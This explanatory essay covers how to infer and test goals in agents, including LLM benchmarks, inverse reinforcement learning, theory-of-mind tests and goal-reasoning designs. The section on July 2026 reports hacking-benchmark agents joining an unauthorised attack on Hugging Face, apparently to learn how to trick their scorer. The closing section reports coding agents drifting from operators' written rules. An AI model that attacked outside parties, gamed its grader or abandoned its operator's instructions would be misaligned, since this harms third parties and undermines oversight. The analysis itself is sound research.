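With 10% of the plan observed, landmark counting had higher precision than GPT-OSS, at 39.4% against 27.6%. GPT-OSS included the true goal in its answers far more often, but it returned about five goals per problem out of an average of 14.5, and five picked at random would include the true one about a third of the time. A program that returned the whole list would score 100% on that measure. GPT-OSS had the higher precision only when the models saw the full plan.

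The problem is clearest in Campus. GPT-4o was 100% accurate there however few of the actions it saw, which Gusmão and colleagues take as a sign that general knowledge is enough in such a small domain. But with 10% of the actions, it returned an average of 1.9 of the two candidate goals, so it could hardly miss the right one. Its precision was 53%, barely above the 50% it would have scored by always naming both.

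The length of the list also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy in the table dipped from 47.3% to 37.1% when the model was given more of the plan. Over the same interval, its list shrank from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4%, so it was getting better at picking out the goal.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on what it already knows about these domains and fails to combine new observations with it, since its accuracy was about the same whether it saw 10% of the plan or all of it. This looks right for Dock-Worker Robots. Even with the complete plan, GPT-4o listed an average of 1.9 of the 7.3 possible goals and was correct 25% of the time, no better than random choice. Over all four domains, the conclusion is too strong. A random list as long as GPT-4o's would have been right about 28% of the time with 10% of the plan and about 13% with all of it. GPT-4o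 kept its accuracy at 44% with a much shorter list, which shows that it made some use of the evidence.

Part of GPT-OSS's lead may come from the amount of reasoning it did before answering. The answer format put the scores before the explanation so that a model could not reason its way to them in the visible answer. But GPT-OSS generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with roughly 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-OSS's tokens were probably reasoning done before the answer, and GPT-5.4 might do better if it also reasoned more.

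The models were also not told that actions could be missing from the middle of the sequence. An action sometimes appeared impossible because the one that prepared for it was absent. In one such case, Qwen's only answer was that the sequence was impossible, and in many others it returned nothing. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a half-built stack for the finished one. These are failures of goal recognition, but clearer instructions might prevent some of them. GPT-5.4 worked out the final stack of ten blocks incorrectly in one problem where it was given the complete plan, so missing actions cannot explain that error.

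Landmark counting took about three seconds per problem, compared with 9 to 17 seconds for the two commercial models and about two minutes for GPT-OSS, which ran on the researchers' own hardware. There seem to be no published results on these problems for newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores don't establish the limit of what language models can do. They also don't measure how much the models relied on familiar names such as "truck" and "package", which would require tests with renamed domains.

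### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning does not need the list that all these recognisers choose from. It tries to find a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. This function assigns a number to each action in each state. Unlike a program that only copies the agent's policy, one that has learned the reward can plan for it in a new place, and may pursue it more effectively than the agent did.

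Some of the ambiguity in this inference is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which actions are best. The ambiguity is more serious when a robot turns right and its goal could be either room B or the charging point next door. Observing the robot in more environments, such as one with the charging point in the left-hand corridor, can show which goal it has.

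Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify an ambiguity that more environments need not resolve. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including any bias or incompetence. Two very different robots can then behave identically:

Reward 1 for turning right and 0 for left, with a planner that picks the highest reward: the robot turns right.

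Reward −1 for turning right and 0 for left, with a planner that picks the lowest reward: the robot turns right.

The second robot always gets what it likes least. A third possibility is a robot with no preferences whose planner turns right whatever the reward. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward.

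Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. The observer can predict every action and would learn nothing by watching longer, but still doesn't know what the agent wants.

The same difficulty appears in the Bayesian calculation if the observer is uncertain about b. Suppose he thinks b is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, where the negative value means that the robot tends to take the worse route. The probability of a right turn is then (0.12 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.5 whether the robot's goal is room A or room B. The probability that the goal is room B stays at 0.1 however many turns he sees, because any sequence of turns has the same probability under both goals. The earlier rise to 0.86 depended on assuming that b was positive.

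An obvious reply is that a robot which always defeats its own wishes is a needlessly complicated idea, and that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces something. The reversed robot needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the ordinary one. The robot without preferences is at least as simple as almost any alternative. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also amount to a program for producing it, so the shortest program for the behaviour cannot be much longer than they are. An observer can take that program, call it the planner and set the reward to zero. (The program may well contain something that works like a goal, but the description no longer counts it as one.)

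The explanation of human behaviour that most of us would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than these, because it has to include forgetfulness, impatience and other biases. A preference for simplicity therefore counts against it. The argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is not true of ordinary languages.

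Confusing the ordinary robot with the reversed one doesn't affect predictions, because both make the same turns in every building. But it matters a great deal to an observer who wants to help, since he would open the door of room B for one and lock it for the other. If he knows nothing about how the agent plans, then whatever he does to help, there is some reward function under which he does at least half as badly as possible.

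Defining a goal as something an agent's actions tend to bring about avoids the problem by convention, since it counts only the ordinary reading. This definition works for delivery robots, but it gives the wrong answer for a beginner at chess who loses every game, because his moves tend to bring about his own defeat. We say he wants to win because we assume that people who play chess usually do, and because we know the kinds of mistakes beginners make.

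Practical methods make such assumptions about rationality explicitly. Inverse planning assumes that the agent is approximately rational, and much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that its mistakes are random. The second assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. If a man who is trying to lose weight buys crisps from a vending machine every night, a program that assumes random errors will assign a higher probability each night to the hypothesis that he wants crisps most. Evans and colleagues handled some such cases by modelling particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferring the bias and the preferences together. This helps when the model includes the right bias.

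Another proposal is to treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited thinking time, which would give the observer grounds for expecting some biases and not others. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and point out that it assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution. They find it more promising that people often agree on when someone is being irrational. This agreement suggests that people share assumptions which a builder could put into the program but couldn't derive from observed behaviour alone. Their result is compatible with inverse reinforcement learning working well on many well-defined tasks, where the builder has already supplied the assumptions.

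### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it is to assign a motive, even with a very full record. In July 2026, the company was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three investigators came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

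The agents may have wanted solutions to their tasks, or they may have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either motive would lead an agent to search Hugging Face's private data, and records of other agents' attempts would help with both.

METR concludes that getting information about the scorer was a more important motive than stealing solutions. Many of the agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. The agents had also worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would check how the answers had been obtained.

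That belief was false, since OpenAI had not included such a check, and the agents could have had full marks without attacking anyone. An observer who assumed that the agents knew how the scoring worked would have seen that the attack did nothing to help them pass the test, and might have looked for a more sinister goal. Baker and colleagues' principle includes the agent's beliefs because an action that is irrational given the facts may be rational given what the agent believes.

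To check the motives more directly, the investigators had AI programs read the reasoning that 100 agents from the busiest hour of arrivals had written down as they worked. The programs found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, so at least 86 showed both. When required to choose one main motive per agent, the programs chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records for a reason other than copying a solution.

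The split is weaker evidence than it looks. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis, often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. The evidence also consists of text that the agents wrote, and their accounts of their own reasons may not be accurate.

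The choice between two motives may also have been too narrow. The programs noted opportunistic exploration in 44 of the 100 agents and a wish to help the other agents in 21. METR found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were generally hoping to find something useful. One agent that became a leading coordinator reasoned that old logs might contain something new even if every attempt recorded in them had failed.

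## Testing whether a predictor uses goals or only patterns

A tester can score a program that labels animal photographs by comparing each label with the animal in the picture. A tester cannot observe a goal directly, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of behaviour fits many goals. Testers therefore usually compare the predicted action with the actual one, which they can observe.

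Ordinary held-out data help little, because they come from the same source as the training data and both kinds of predictor can score well on them. On the delivery robot's old runs, a table that pairs shelves with turns and a predictor that works from the floor plan both score 100%. A predictor can even score better on held-out data while modelling causes less accurately, as in causal confusion. The tester has to create cases where a predictor that uses the goal and one that doesn't give different answers.

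### Scoring a whole situation

Engineers in information fusion have a related problem. They can check a radar operator's report of "missile, heading 270" against the actual missile. But a situation also includes relations, such as which ship the missile is aimed at, and there is no standard way to score a description of these relations. According to *An Expanded Framework for Situation Control*, no formal scheme for what a situation consists of is widely used, and researchers have done little work on comparing situations.

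The review lists some candidate measures. One is how much editing it takes to make one sequence of events match another. Another treats each situation as a graph, with entities as points and relations as lines, and measures how much the two graphs differ. A simple measure for sets is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the total number of distinct items across the two sets.

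Suppose a missile is heading for a tanker that a frigate is protecting, and a program reports that the missile is heading for the frigate. The program gets all three objects right, for an object score of 100%, but only one of the two relations. The true and reported sets share one relation out of three distinct ones, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. If the tester also counts the objects, the sets share four items out of six and the similarity rises to 0.67. Neither figure reflects that the commander would defend the wrong ship. The tester also has to decide whether "threatens" and "is aimed at" count as the same relation.

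Most tests of goal use avoid this problem by reducing the situation to one choice between two actions.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because pressing has paid off before. Adams and Dickinson separated these explanations in the early 1980s with an experiment called outcome devaluation. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the usual version:

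1. The rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness.
3. The rat returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

If the rat is acting on what each lever produces, it should press less on the lever for the spoiled flavour, starting with the first presses. If it is relying on how rewarding each lever was in the past, the illness makes no difference to its choice. The second lever is a control, because a rat that merely felt unwell would press both levers less.

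Experimenters have observed both results. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, they let rats eat their fill of one food and then gave them five minutes with the levers and no food. All three groups pressed less for the food they had just eaten, whatever drug treatment they had received. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had been ill after eating sucrose pellets ate far fewer of them, but pressed as much as healthy rats while the levers delivered no pellets. Their dislike of the pellets reduced their pressing only once the levers delivered pellets again.

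The levers must deliver nothing during the test, because if food came, an animal acting from habit would soon learn from the bad taste and look like one that had foreseen it. The same applies to a machine. If a predictor is told that room A has closed and that its post now goes to room B, the first prediction after the news is the informative one, since a program that counts turns would also learn to predict room B after enough new runs.

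Before marking an observer's predictions about an agent, the tester needs to establish whether the agent is acting on goals or from habit. A rat with a strong habit will keep pressing even though it dislikes the pellets, so an observer who reasons from that dislike will be wrong. According to Akam and colleagues' review of this work, long training can turn an action that depended on its outcome into one that doesn't. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that habit takes little computation because it only looks up stored values, while planning takes more computation and adapts faster.

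### The two-step task

Devaluation yields one brief comparison after long training. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that produces evidence throughout a session (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). A participant chooses option A or B and arrives at screen a or b. Option A leads to screen a 70% of the time and to screen b 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. On the second screen the participant chooses again, and wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the participant always has something to learn.

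Suppose the participant chooses A, lands on screen b by the rare route, and wins. A habit learner strengthens the choice that came before the win, so it tends to repeat A. A planner raises its estimate of screen b and then asks how best to get back there. If both screens were worth 0.5 before and the win lifts screen b to 0.6, the planner's values are

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

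The planner therefore switches to B. Working through the other cases in the same way gives these predictions for the next first choice:

| Last trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare route, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Common route, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare route, no win | Switches | Repeats |

The two columns differ only after a rare route, which occurs on about 30% of trials. On the other 70%, a tester can't use this measure to tell a habit learner from a planner.

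Daw and colleagues gave the task to 17 people, for 201 trials each. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a habit learner, but the effect also depended on the route, as it would for a planner. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for habit and 39% for planning. A single person can therefore use both goals and patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cites an experiment in which loading people's working memory reduced the share of planning.

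Akam and colleagues found a way to pass this test without planning. Their simulated agent treats the last result as a cue:

- win on screen a: choose A
- win on screen b: choose B
- no win on screen a: choose B
- no win on screen b: choose A.

These four lines contain no probabilities and no forecast, but they reproduce the planner's column exactly. The agent can learn them by trial and error. On Akam and colleagues' simplified version of the task, it won more often than an ordinary habit learner, so an animal with plenty of practice would have a reason to learn them. Standard analyses classify this agent as a planner.

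The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a habit learner won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found no gain from planning. In the simplified version, which has more predictable routes and larger differences between good and bad screens, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the habit learner 59.4%. But these changes also made the ordinary habit learner show the planner's pattern in the simplest analysis, because the option it already favoured tended to be the one that was currently better. Correcting for this removed the false result.

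A tester could distinguish the four-line rule from planning by changing which screen each choice usually leads to. If a participant who has just won on screen b is told that A now usually leads there, planning will give A, but the rule will still give B until experience corrects it.

The spaceship game in Centaur's training data is a version of this task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests what models like Centaur use to predict people's choices in the game by removing the instructions. The full prompt explains the game and states the player's goal, which is to collect as much treasure and as little antimatter as possible. The stripped prompt starts at the first trial. If a model predicts equally well from the stripped prompt, it didn't need the stated goal, though it might have inferred the goal from the player's earlier choices. A more revealing test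 would reverse the stated goal so that the player wants antimatter, and compare the model's predictions with the choices of people who played under that instruction.

### Keeping the goal and changing the path

The tests described so far change the value of an outcome or the route to it, then check whether the choice changes. Developmental psychologists have a design that works for infants, who can't follow instructions. In Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either along a new path for the same toy or along the old path for the other toy. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, which suggests they had expected it to go for the same toy and were less concerned with its path.

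A version of this test for the robot would move room A's office to the other side of the building. A predictor that has learned that the robot goes left would still predict left, while one that has learned that it goes to room A would predict right.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues published in 2021, applies this idea to machines. The benchmark shows a program short animations in which a simple shape moves around a grid and repeatedly goes to one of two objects. It then shows two endings, one that fits the shape's apparent preference and one that doesn't. A large prediction error is the equivalent of a long look, so the program passes if its error is larger for the ending that doesn't fit. Comparing the two endings matters because an unusual movement can produce a large error whether or not it fits the goal.

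The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tried did not show the infants' pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later built a Bayesian model that uses a form of inverse planning to infer the shape's preferences from its movements, and it was almost perfect on most of the tasks. This shows that a program can solve the tasks by reasoning about goals, but the builders had supplied the idea that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently, which the neural networks had to learn from examples.

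### Keeping the structure and changing the names

A predictor may also rely on familiar words. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about blocks and lorries, so it may predict the usual next step from those names without working it out.

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested this for planning by replacing the names of actions and relations in Blocks World problems with unrelated words. For example, "stack" might become "overcome" and "pick up" might become "attack". The prompt defines each new word, and every plan that worked before still works after translation. An ordinary planning program would do equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the everyday meanings of the names.

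Language models from 2023 and early 2024 solved a fair share of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half the renamed ones. These models are old, and their scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do, but the design is still useful because a tester can invent new names in seconds.

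A model that can plan may still score lower after renaming, because a replacement word such as "attack" has associations that could mislead it. Random strings of letters avoid this problem but are harder to keep track of, for people as well as models. Renaming tests only whether a system depends on familiar words, so a system could pass by manipulating the symbols correctly and still be poor at working out what someone wants.

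### Asking for the belief and the action separately

The false-belief test is the standard psychological test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about another person's mind. In a well-known version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it. A child who expects Maxi to look in the cupboard has allowed for what Maxi doesn't know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the story and its answer are all over the internet, so they are probably in the training data of most language models.

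In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) asked three questions about each of a set of new stories. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould (mental state)? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould (behaviour)? If she paid, was that reasonable (judgement of behaviour)? Language models drafted 3,600 stories from ten everyday settings, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved.

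Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A later version of the paper includes GPT-5. Among the results were:

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The low scores are informative because they are far below the 50% or so that a model would get by guessing if it didn't understand the question. GPT-4o's 15.3% means that it usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as though she knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, which is what people usually do when they know about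 a snake. It gave the same answer when asked to think step by step, reasoning that the neighbour would put safety first.

Models scored much higher when the prompt included their own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. The models could infer what Mary knew and could often use it, but they often failed to do so unless the prompt restated it.

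The high scores are weaker evidence than the low ones. In every SimpleToM story the character lacks the crucial information, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. A program could also get the behaviour question right by ignoring the mould and choosing what shoppers normally do. A test could rule out both shortcuts by pairing each story with one in which the character does know, for instance because the chips are in a clear bag, and giving credit only when both predictions are right. Gu and colleagues already have most of the material for this test, since their checkers also approved an action for the case in which the character somehow knew.

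Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test on three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on mental states but 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding brief extra training before each question raised it to 69.7%. Giving the model examples with answers instead raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

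Saxena and colleagues distinguish two explanations for the gap. The model may be unable to infer an action from a belief, or it may have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. They take the gains as support for the second explanation, but say that improvement with help doesn't prove the model had the knowledge beforehand. They are right to be cautious, especially about the answered examples, which may have taught the model patterns in the test's answers.

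The size of the gap depends on the test. On SimpleToM it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models, but on OpenToM, which also asks about people's beliefs, it never exceeded 8.5. The scoring procedure seems to matter as well. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same stories, Gu and colleagues reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% on the three questions, while Saxena and colleagues found 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2%. Saxena and colleagues scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which may account for some of the difference.

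*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asks models to plan and act so that someone else ends up with a particular belief, rather than answer questions about a story. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks, human participants on about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. (These rates are calculated from the differences between groups that the study reports, given that the weakest model never succeeded.) A single score for "theory of mind" would hide how much GPT-5's performance varies by task. It did better than people at producing a false belief, but on SimpleToM it often failed to predict what a person with an ordinary gap in her knowledge would do. In *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that has models spell out the beliefs in a story, its scores ranged from 73 to 91 across seven kinds of task.

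There seem to be no published SimpleToM results for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the best current systems still show the gap.

### Abilities without good tests

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework for comparing AI systems with people. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties and would show where a system falls in the range of human scores for each one. The human scores would come from adults with at least an upper secondary education, doing the same tasks as the AI systems under the same conditions. The researchers consider existing benchmarks useful for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but see large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

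Two of those four are central to situation analysis: social cognition, which in their scheme includes theory of mind, and metacognition, which includes a system's knowledge of its own tendencies. Google also announced a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, to build some of the missing tests, according to the accompanying blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

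The framework specifies private test items, because a system that has already seen the solutions may score well without having the general ability. It also specifies independent checking and a variety of formats. The two sets of scores for Llama-3.1-8B show why varied formats matter.

Burnell and colleagues deliberately assess what a system can do, not how it does it. But their definition of reasoning typically excludes automatic pattern matching, and a tester who looks only at results can't apply that exclusion directly. The best available substitute is to find cases where pattern matching would give the wrong result.

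### Could a large enough pattern matcher pass?

Akam and colleagues' four-line rule illustrates a general objection. Any test has a finite number of questions, so a table of correct answers would pass it without modelling goals. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation of a given length. A language model is trained on so much text that its training data might act as such a table, with small adjustments for new wording. On this view, the model could still answer by lookup after a change to the goal, the path or the names, because the table would cover the new questions too.

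The objection is sound for a fixed, public test. Testers usually answer it by generating the cases after the predictor is finished, from a set too large to store in a table. Suppose the robot's building has ten rooms, ten shelves, one for each room, and twelve passages that can be open or blocked. There are 3,628,800 ways to match shelves with rooms and 4,096 combinations of passages, which makes about 14.9 billion arrangements. A log of a million runs, each in a different arrangement, would cover less than 0.01% of them. A predictor that is right on 190 of 200 arrangements drawn at random can't be looking up those cases.

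A predictor that does well on new cases might still be using a shortcut. For example, if the shortest open path nearly always has the fewest turns, the predictor could succeed by counting turns. Adding more cases from the same generator would not expose this, because they share the same regularities. SimpleToM's stories are new and varied, but a program could exploit the fact that the character never knows the key information. The tester should therefore also vary how the cases are made and look for simple rules that would pass. If such a rule does as well as the predictor, the test has not shown that the predictor uses goals.

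Even if a predictor handles every new arrangement, someone who shares Diau's view can still say it did so by matching them to a stored structure, as with room C. No test of behaviour can therefore determine whether the predictor uses goals or only patterns.

People may not always reason about goals either. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) considers the possibility that adults persuade one another mostly by association, without working out how a remark will change the other person's beliefs. It suggests that they may first have learned these associations by trying things out and seeing how others reacted. If so, a person who now passes a test by association may once have needed something closer to a causal model. Human scores on the same items are a useful comparison, but matching scores don't show that either the machine or the people reasoned about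 goals.

### A checklist for the tester

1. Find out the agent's goal from something other than its behaviour, and check that the agent responds when the goal changes.
2. Before running the test, write down a case where habit and goal lead to different actions, with the right answer.
3. Change one thing at a time, and score the first prediction after the change, before any feedback.
4. Pair each case with one that needs the opposite answer, and require both to be right.
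5. Run simple rivals on the same cases: the commonest action, the last action repeated, the same answer every time.
6. Draw the final cases after the predictor is finished, with new names and layouts and from more than one generator.
7. Report belief and action scores separately, with and without reminders, beside the scores of people who had the same instructions.

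## Building an agent that represents and revises its own goals

A builder can store an agent's goal in the agent as data. A person can then read the goal instead of inferring it from evidence, as an outside tester must, and the agent's program can check the goal against events and keep, suspend or replace it.

### A goal the program can read

Neither the delivery robot's two-line rule nor the reward-trained Frostbite network contains a record of its goal that someone could read or edit.

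Suppose the robot instead has a planner and a record that reads "parcel 17, destination room B, priority 3, active". The planner looks up the destination and works out a route. If someone changes the destination to room A, the planner's next route leads there. The record counts as the robot's goal because the robot's choice of actions depends on it. If the same words only appeared on the robot's screen and the planner never read them, they would be just a label.

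An agent with such a record can also change it. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) defines the term as the process in which an agent keeps reasoning about its current goals and may change them. In its simplest form, this is a function β(s, g) → g′ that takes the current state s and goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be new. If a builder could list the right goal for every situation, the agent would only have to look it up, which Aha regards as a degenerate case. Goal reasoning is useful when nobody can write the full list and a human operator isn't always available.

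### The belief-desire-intention loop

An early design for such agents came from philosophy. Michael Bratman described human planning in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions in 1987, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the idea into a formal design for programs in 1991. The agent keeps a separate store for each. Beliefs are what it takes to be true, desires are states it would prefer (some of which may conflict), and intentions are the desires it has committed itself to, along with plans for achieving them. The program then repeats a loop:

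1. Read the sensors and update the beliefs.
2. Work out which desires are achievable, given those beliefs.
3. Commit to one or more of them as intentions.
4. Choose a plan and carry out its next action.
5. Drop any intention that the agent has achieved, can no longer achieve or no longer has a reason to pursue.

A delivery robot with a parcel on board and its battery at 30% may have two desires, to deliver the parcel and to recharge. It believes that the trip to room B will use 5% of the battery, so it commits to the delivery and leaves charging until later.

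It is hard to decide how often an agent should reconsider its goals. A robot that weighs delivery against charging at every step may turn back and forth at a junction, while one that never reconsiders will keep driving towards a room that has closed. Kinny and Georgeff compared such agents in simulation in 1991 and found that sticking to a plan worked better when the world changed slowly, while frequent reconsideration worked better when it changed fast.

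### Goal-driven autonomy

Goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced in 2010, makes a failed prediction the signal to reconsider. Its planner produces a plan together with the state it expects after each action. For example, the delivery robot might find its corridor blocked on the way to room B:

1. **Prediction.** After its fourth step past the junction, the robot expects to be four metres along the corridor with clear floor ahead.
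2. **Discrepancy detection.** It is only three metres along, and its range sensor reports an object directly in front. The difference is larger than the permitted error.
3. **Explanation.** The program searches for events that could have caused these readings. A box, a jammed wheel or a person lying on the floor would each stop the robot. The wheels still turn and the object is warm, so the program concludes that someone has fallen.
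4. **Goal formulation.** A rule links a fallen person to the goal "a member of staff knows about this", with priority 9.
5. **Goal management.** The delivery has priority 3, so the robot suspends it and messages reception. Once someone replies, the delivery becomes the active goal again, and the planner finds a route through the back passage that is four steps longer.

If the object had been a box, the robot would have kept its goal and gone straight to the back passage. The same discrepancy can therefore require a new route or a new goal, depending on the explanation.

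The builder has to decide how large an error to permit. If the limit is too small, a worn patch of carpet will trigger a search for explanations on every run, and if it is too large, the robot will push against the fallen person before it detects a problem. The program can only choose explanations from its list of possible events, and in this example the new goal came from a rule the builder wrote. If nobody thought of burst pipes, the robot will have no goal for them. Researchers have therefore tried to have agents learn which goals suit which states.

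Bobrow and colleagues built a simulated driver with a similar design, described in the workshop collection *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013). When the car loses its grip on ice in a turn, the basic program turns the wheel further to get back on its route, and the car hits a building. With the monitoring layer on, the program detects that the car is not responding as predicted. It suspends the route and makes regaining control its goal, so it steers in the direction of movement and brakes. The car misses the turn but stops safely, and the program plans a new route. It also records ice as a hazard and drives around the next patch.

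### Trials at sea and in simulated air combat

Aha's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory put goal-driven autonomy on a small underwater vehicle that had to survey an area and return to its launch point. During the survey, the researchers simulated the arrival of another vessel. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it was supposed to note the vessel and carry on. If it also detected sonar pings, which meant the vessel was hunting for it, it was supposed to retreat to a safe point and resume the survey when the pings stopped.

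The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay, where the other vessel was still simulated. The trials included cases that needed opposite responses, so a program that always retreated would have failed. But the rule "retreat while there are pings, otherwise survey" would have passed every trial, and the researchers had specified retreat as the right response. The results show that the whole cycle can run on a small on-board computer and tolerate some sensor noise, but not that it can find a good goal in a situation its builders did not foresee.

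A second system, the tactical battle manager, provides better evidence that the parts of the cycle help. It controls drones that accompany a human pilot, and it represents a goal as a set of preferred levels for several desires, such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy's movements. In 200 simulated battles between teams of four aircraft, it won 165 and lost 5 against a program written with the help of former fighter pilots. This result doesn't show how much goal reasoning contributed, because the manager also used learned models of weapon ranges and a library of team tactics. Aha therefore tested the manager against versions of itself with simplified parts. The full version beat them all by a statistically significant margin, winning 127 battles and losing 50 against the version in which every part was simplified.

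In 2013, Aha and colleagues wrote that goal reasoning had no mature application, and in 2018 Aha still counted few. He also warned that goal reasoning is inherently dangerous without proper constraints, since an agent could replace the goal its operator wanted.

### Where a language-model agent keeps its goal

A language-model agent runs a model in a loop, in which a program gives the model the text so far, called the context, carries out the action the model writes, and adds the result to the context. The agent usually has no single record that fixes its goal, and the sources that shape the goal can conflict. Its instructions state a goal, and its notes and summaries may restate it. Training also leaves the model with tendencies, such as a preference for secure code, which are stored in its numerical weights rather than as readable sentences.

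An agent's instructions may conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to maximise a fund's profits, then in a user message to minimise its emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, mostly followed the user.

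Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether coding agents keep following written instructions that conflict with their trained tendencies. They gave each agent 12 tasks in a row and a file of standing rules. In one experiment, the rules required the agent to save time by reusing an earlier security check, while the code contained comments arguing for a new one. GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. Many people would approve of the extra security check, but the agent was no longer following the operator's written goal. When the rule and the comments were reversed, GPT-5 mini drifted little. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both versions of this rule, but it did break a rule when comments appealed to privacy. The researchers concede that the rules were somewhat contrived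 and that they can't be sure what caused the drift.

Notes become important when the context grows longer than the model can take in. The program then has the model replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that agents reliably obeyed a standing rule while it was visible but broke it after a summary left it out. Copying the rule unchanged into the new context, which added about 47 tokens, reduced violations to 0%, although Chen also reports cases where this fails. The method in *RECAP* (2026) likewise keeps the original task instruction and summarises only the steps in between.

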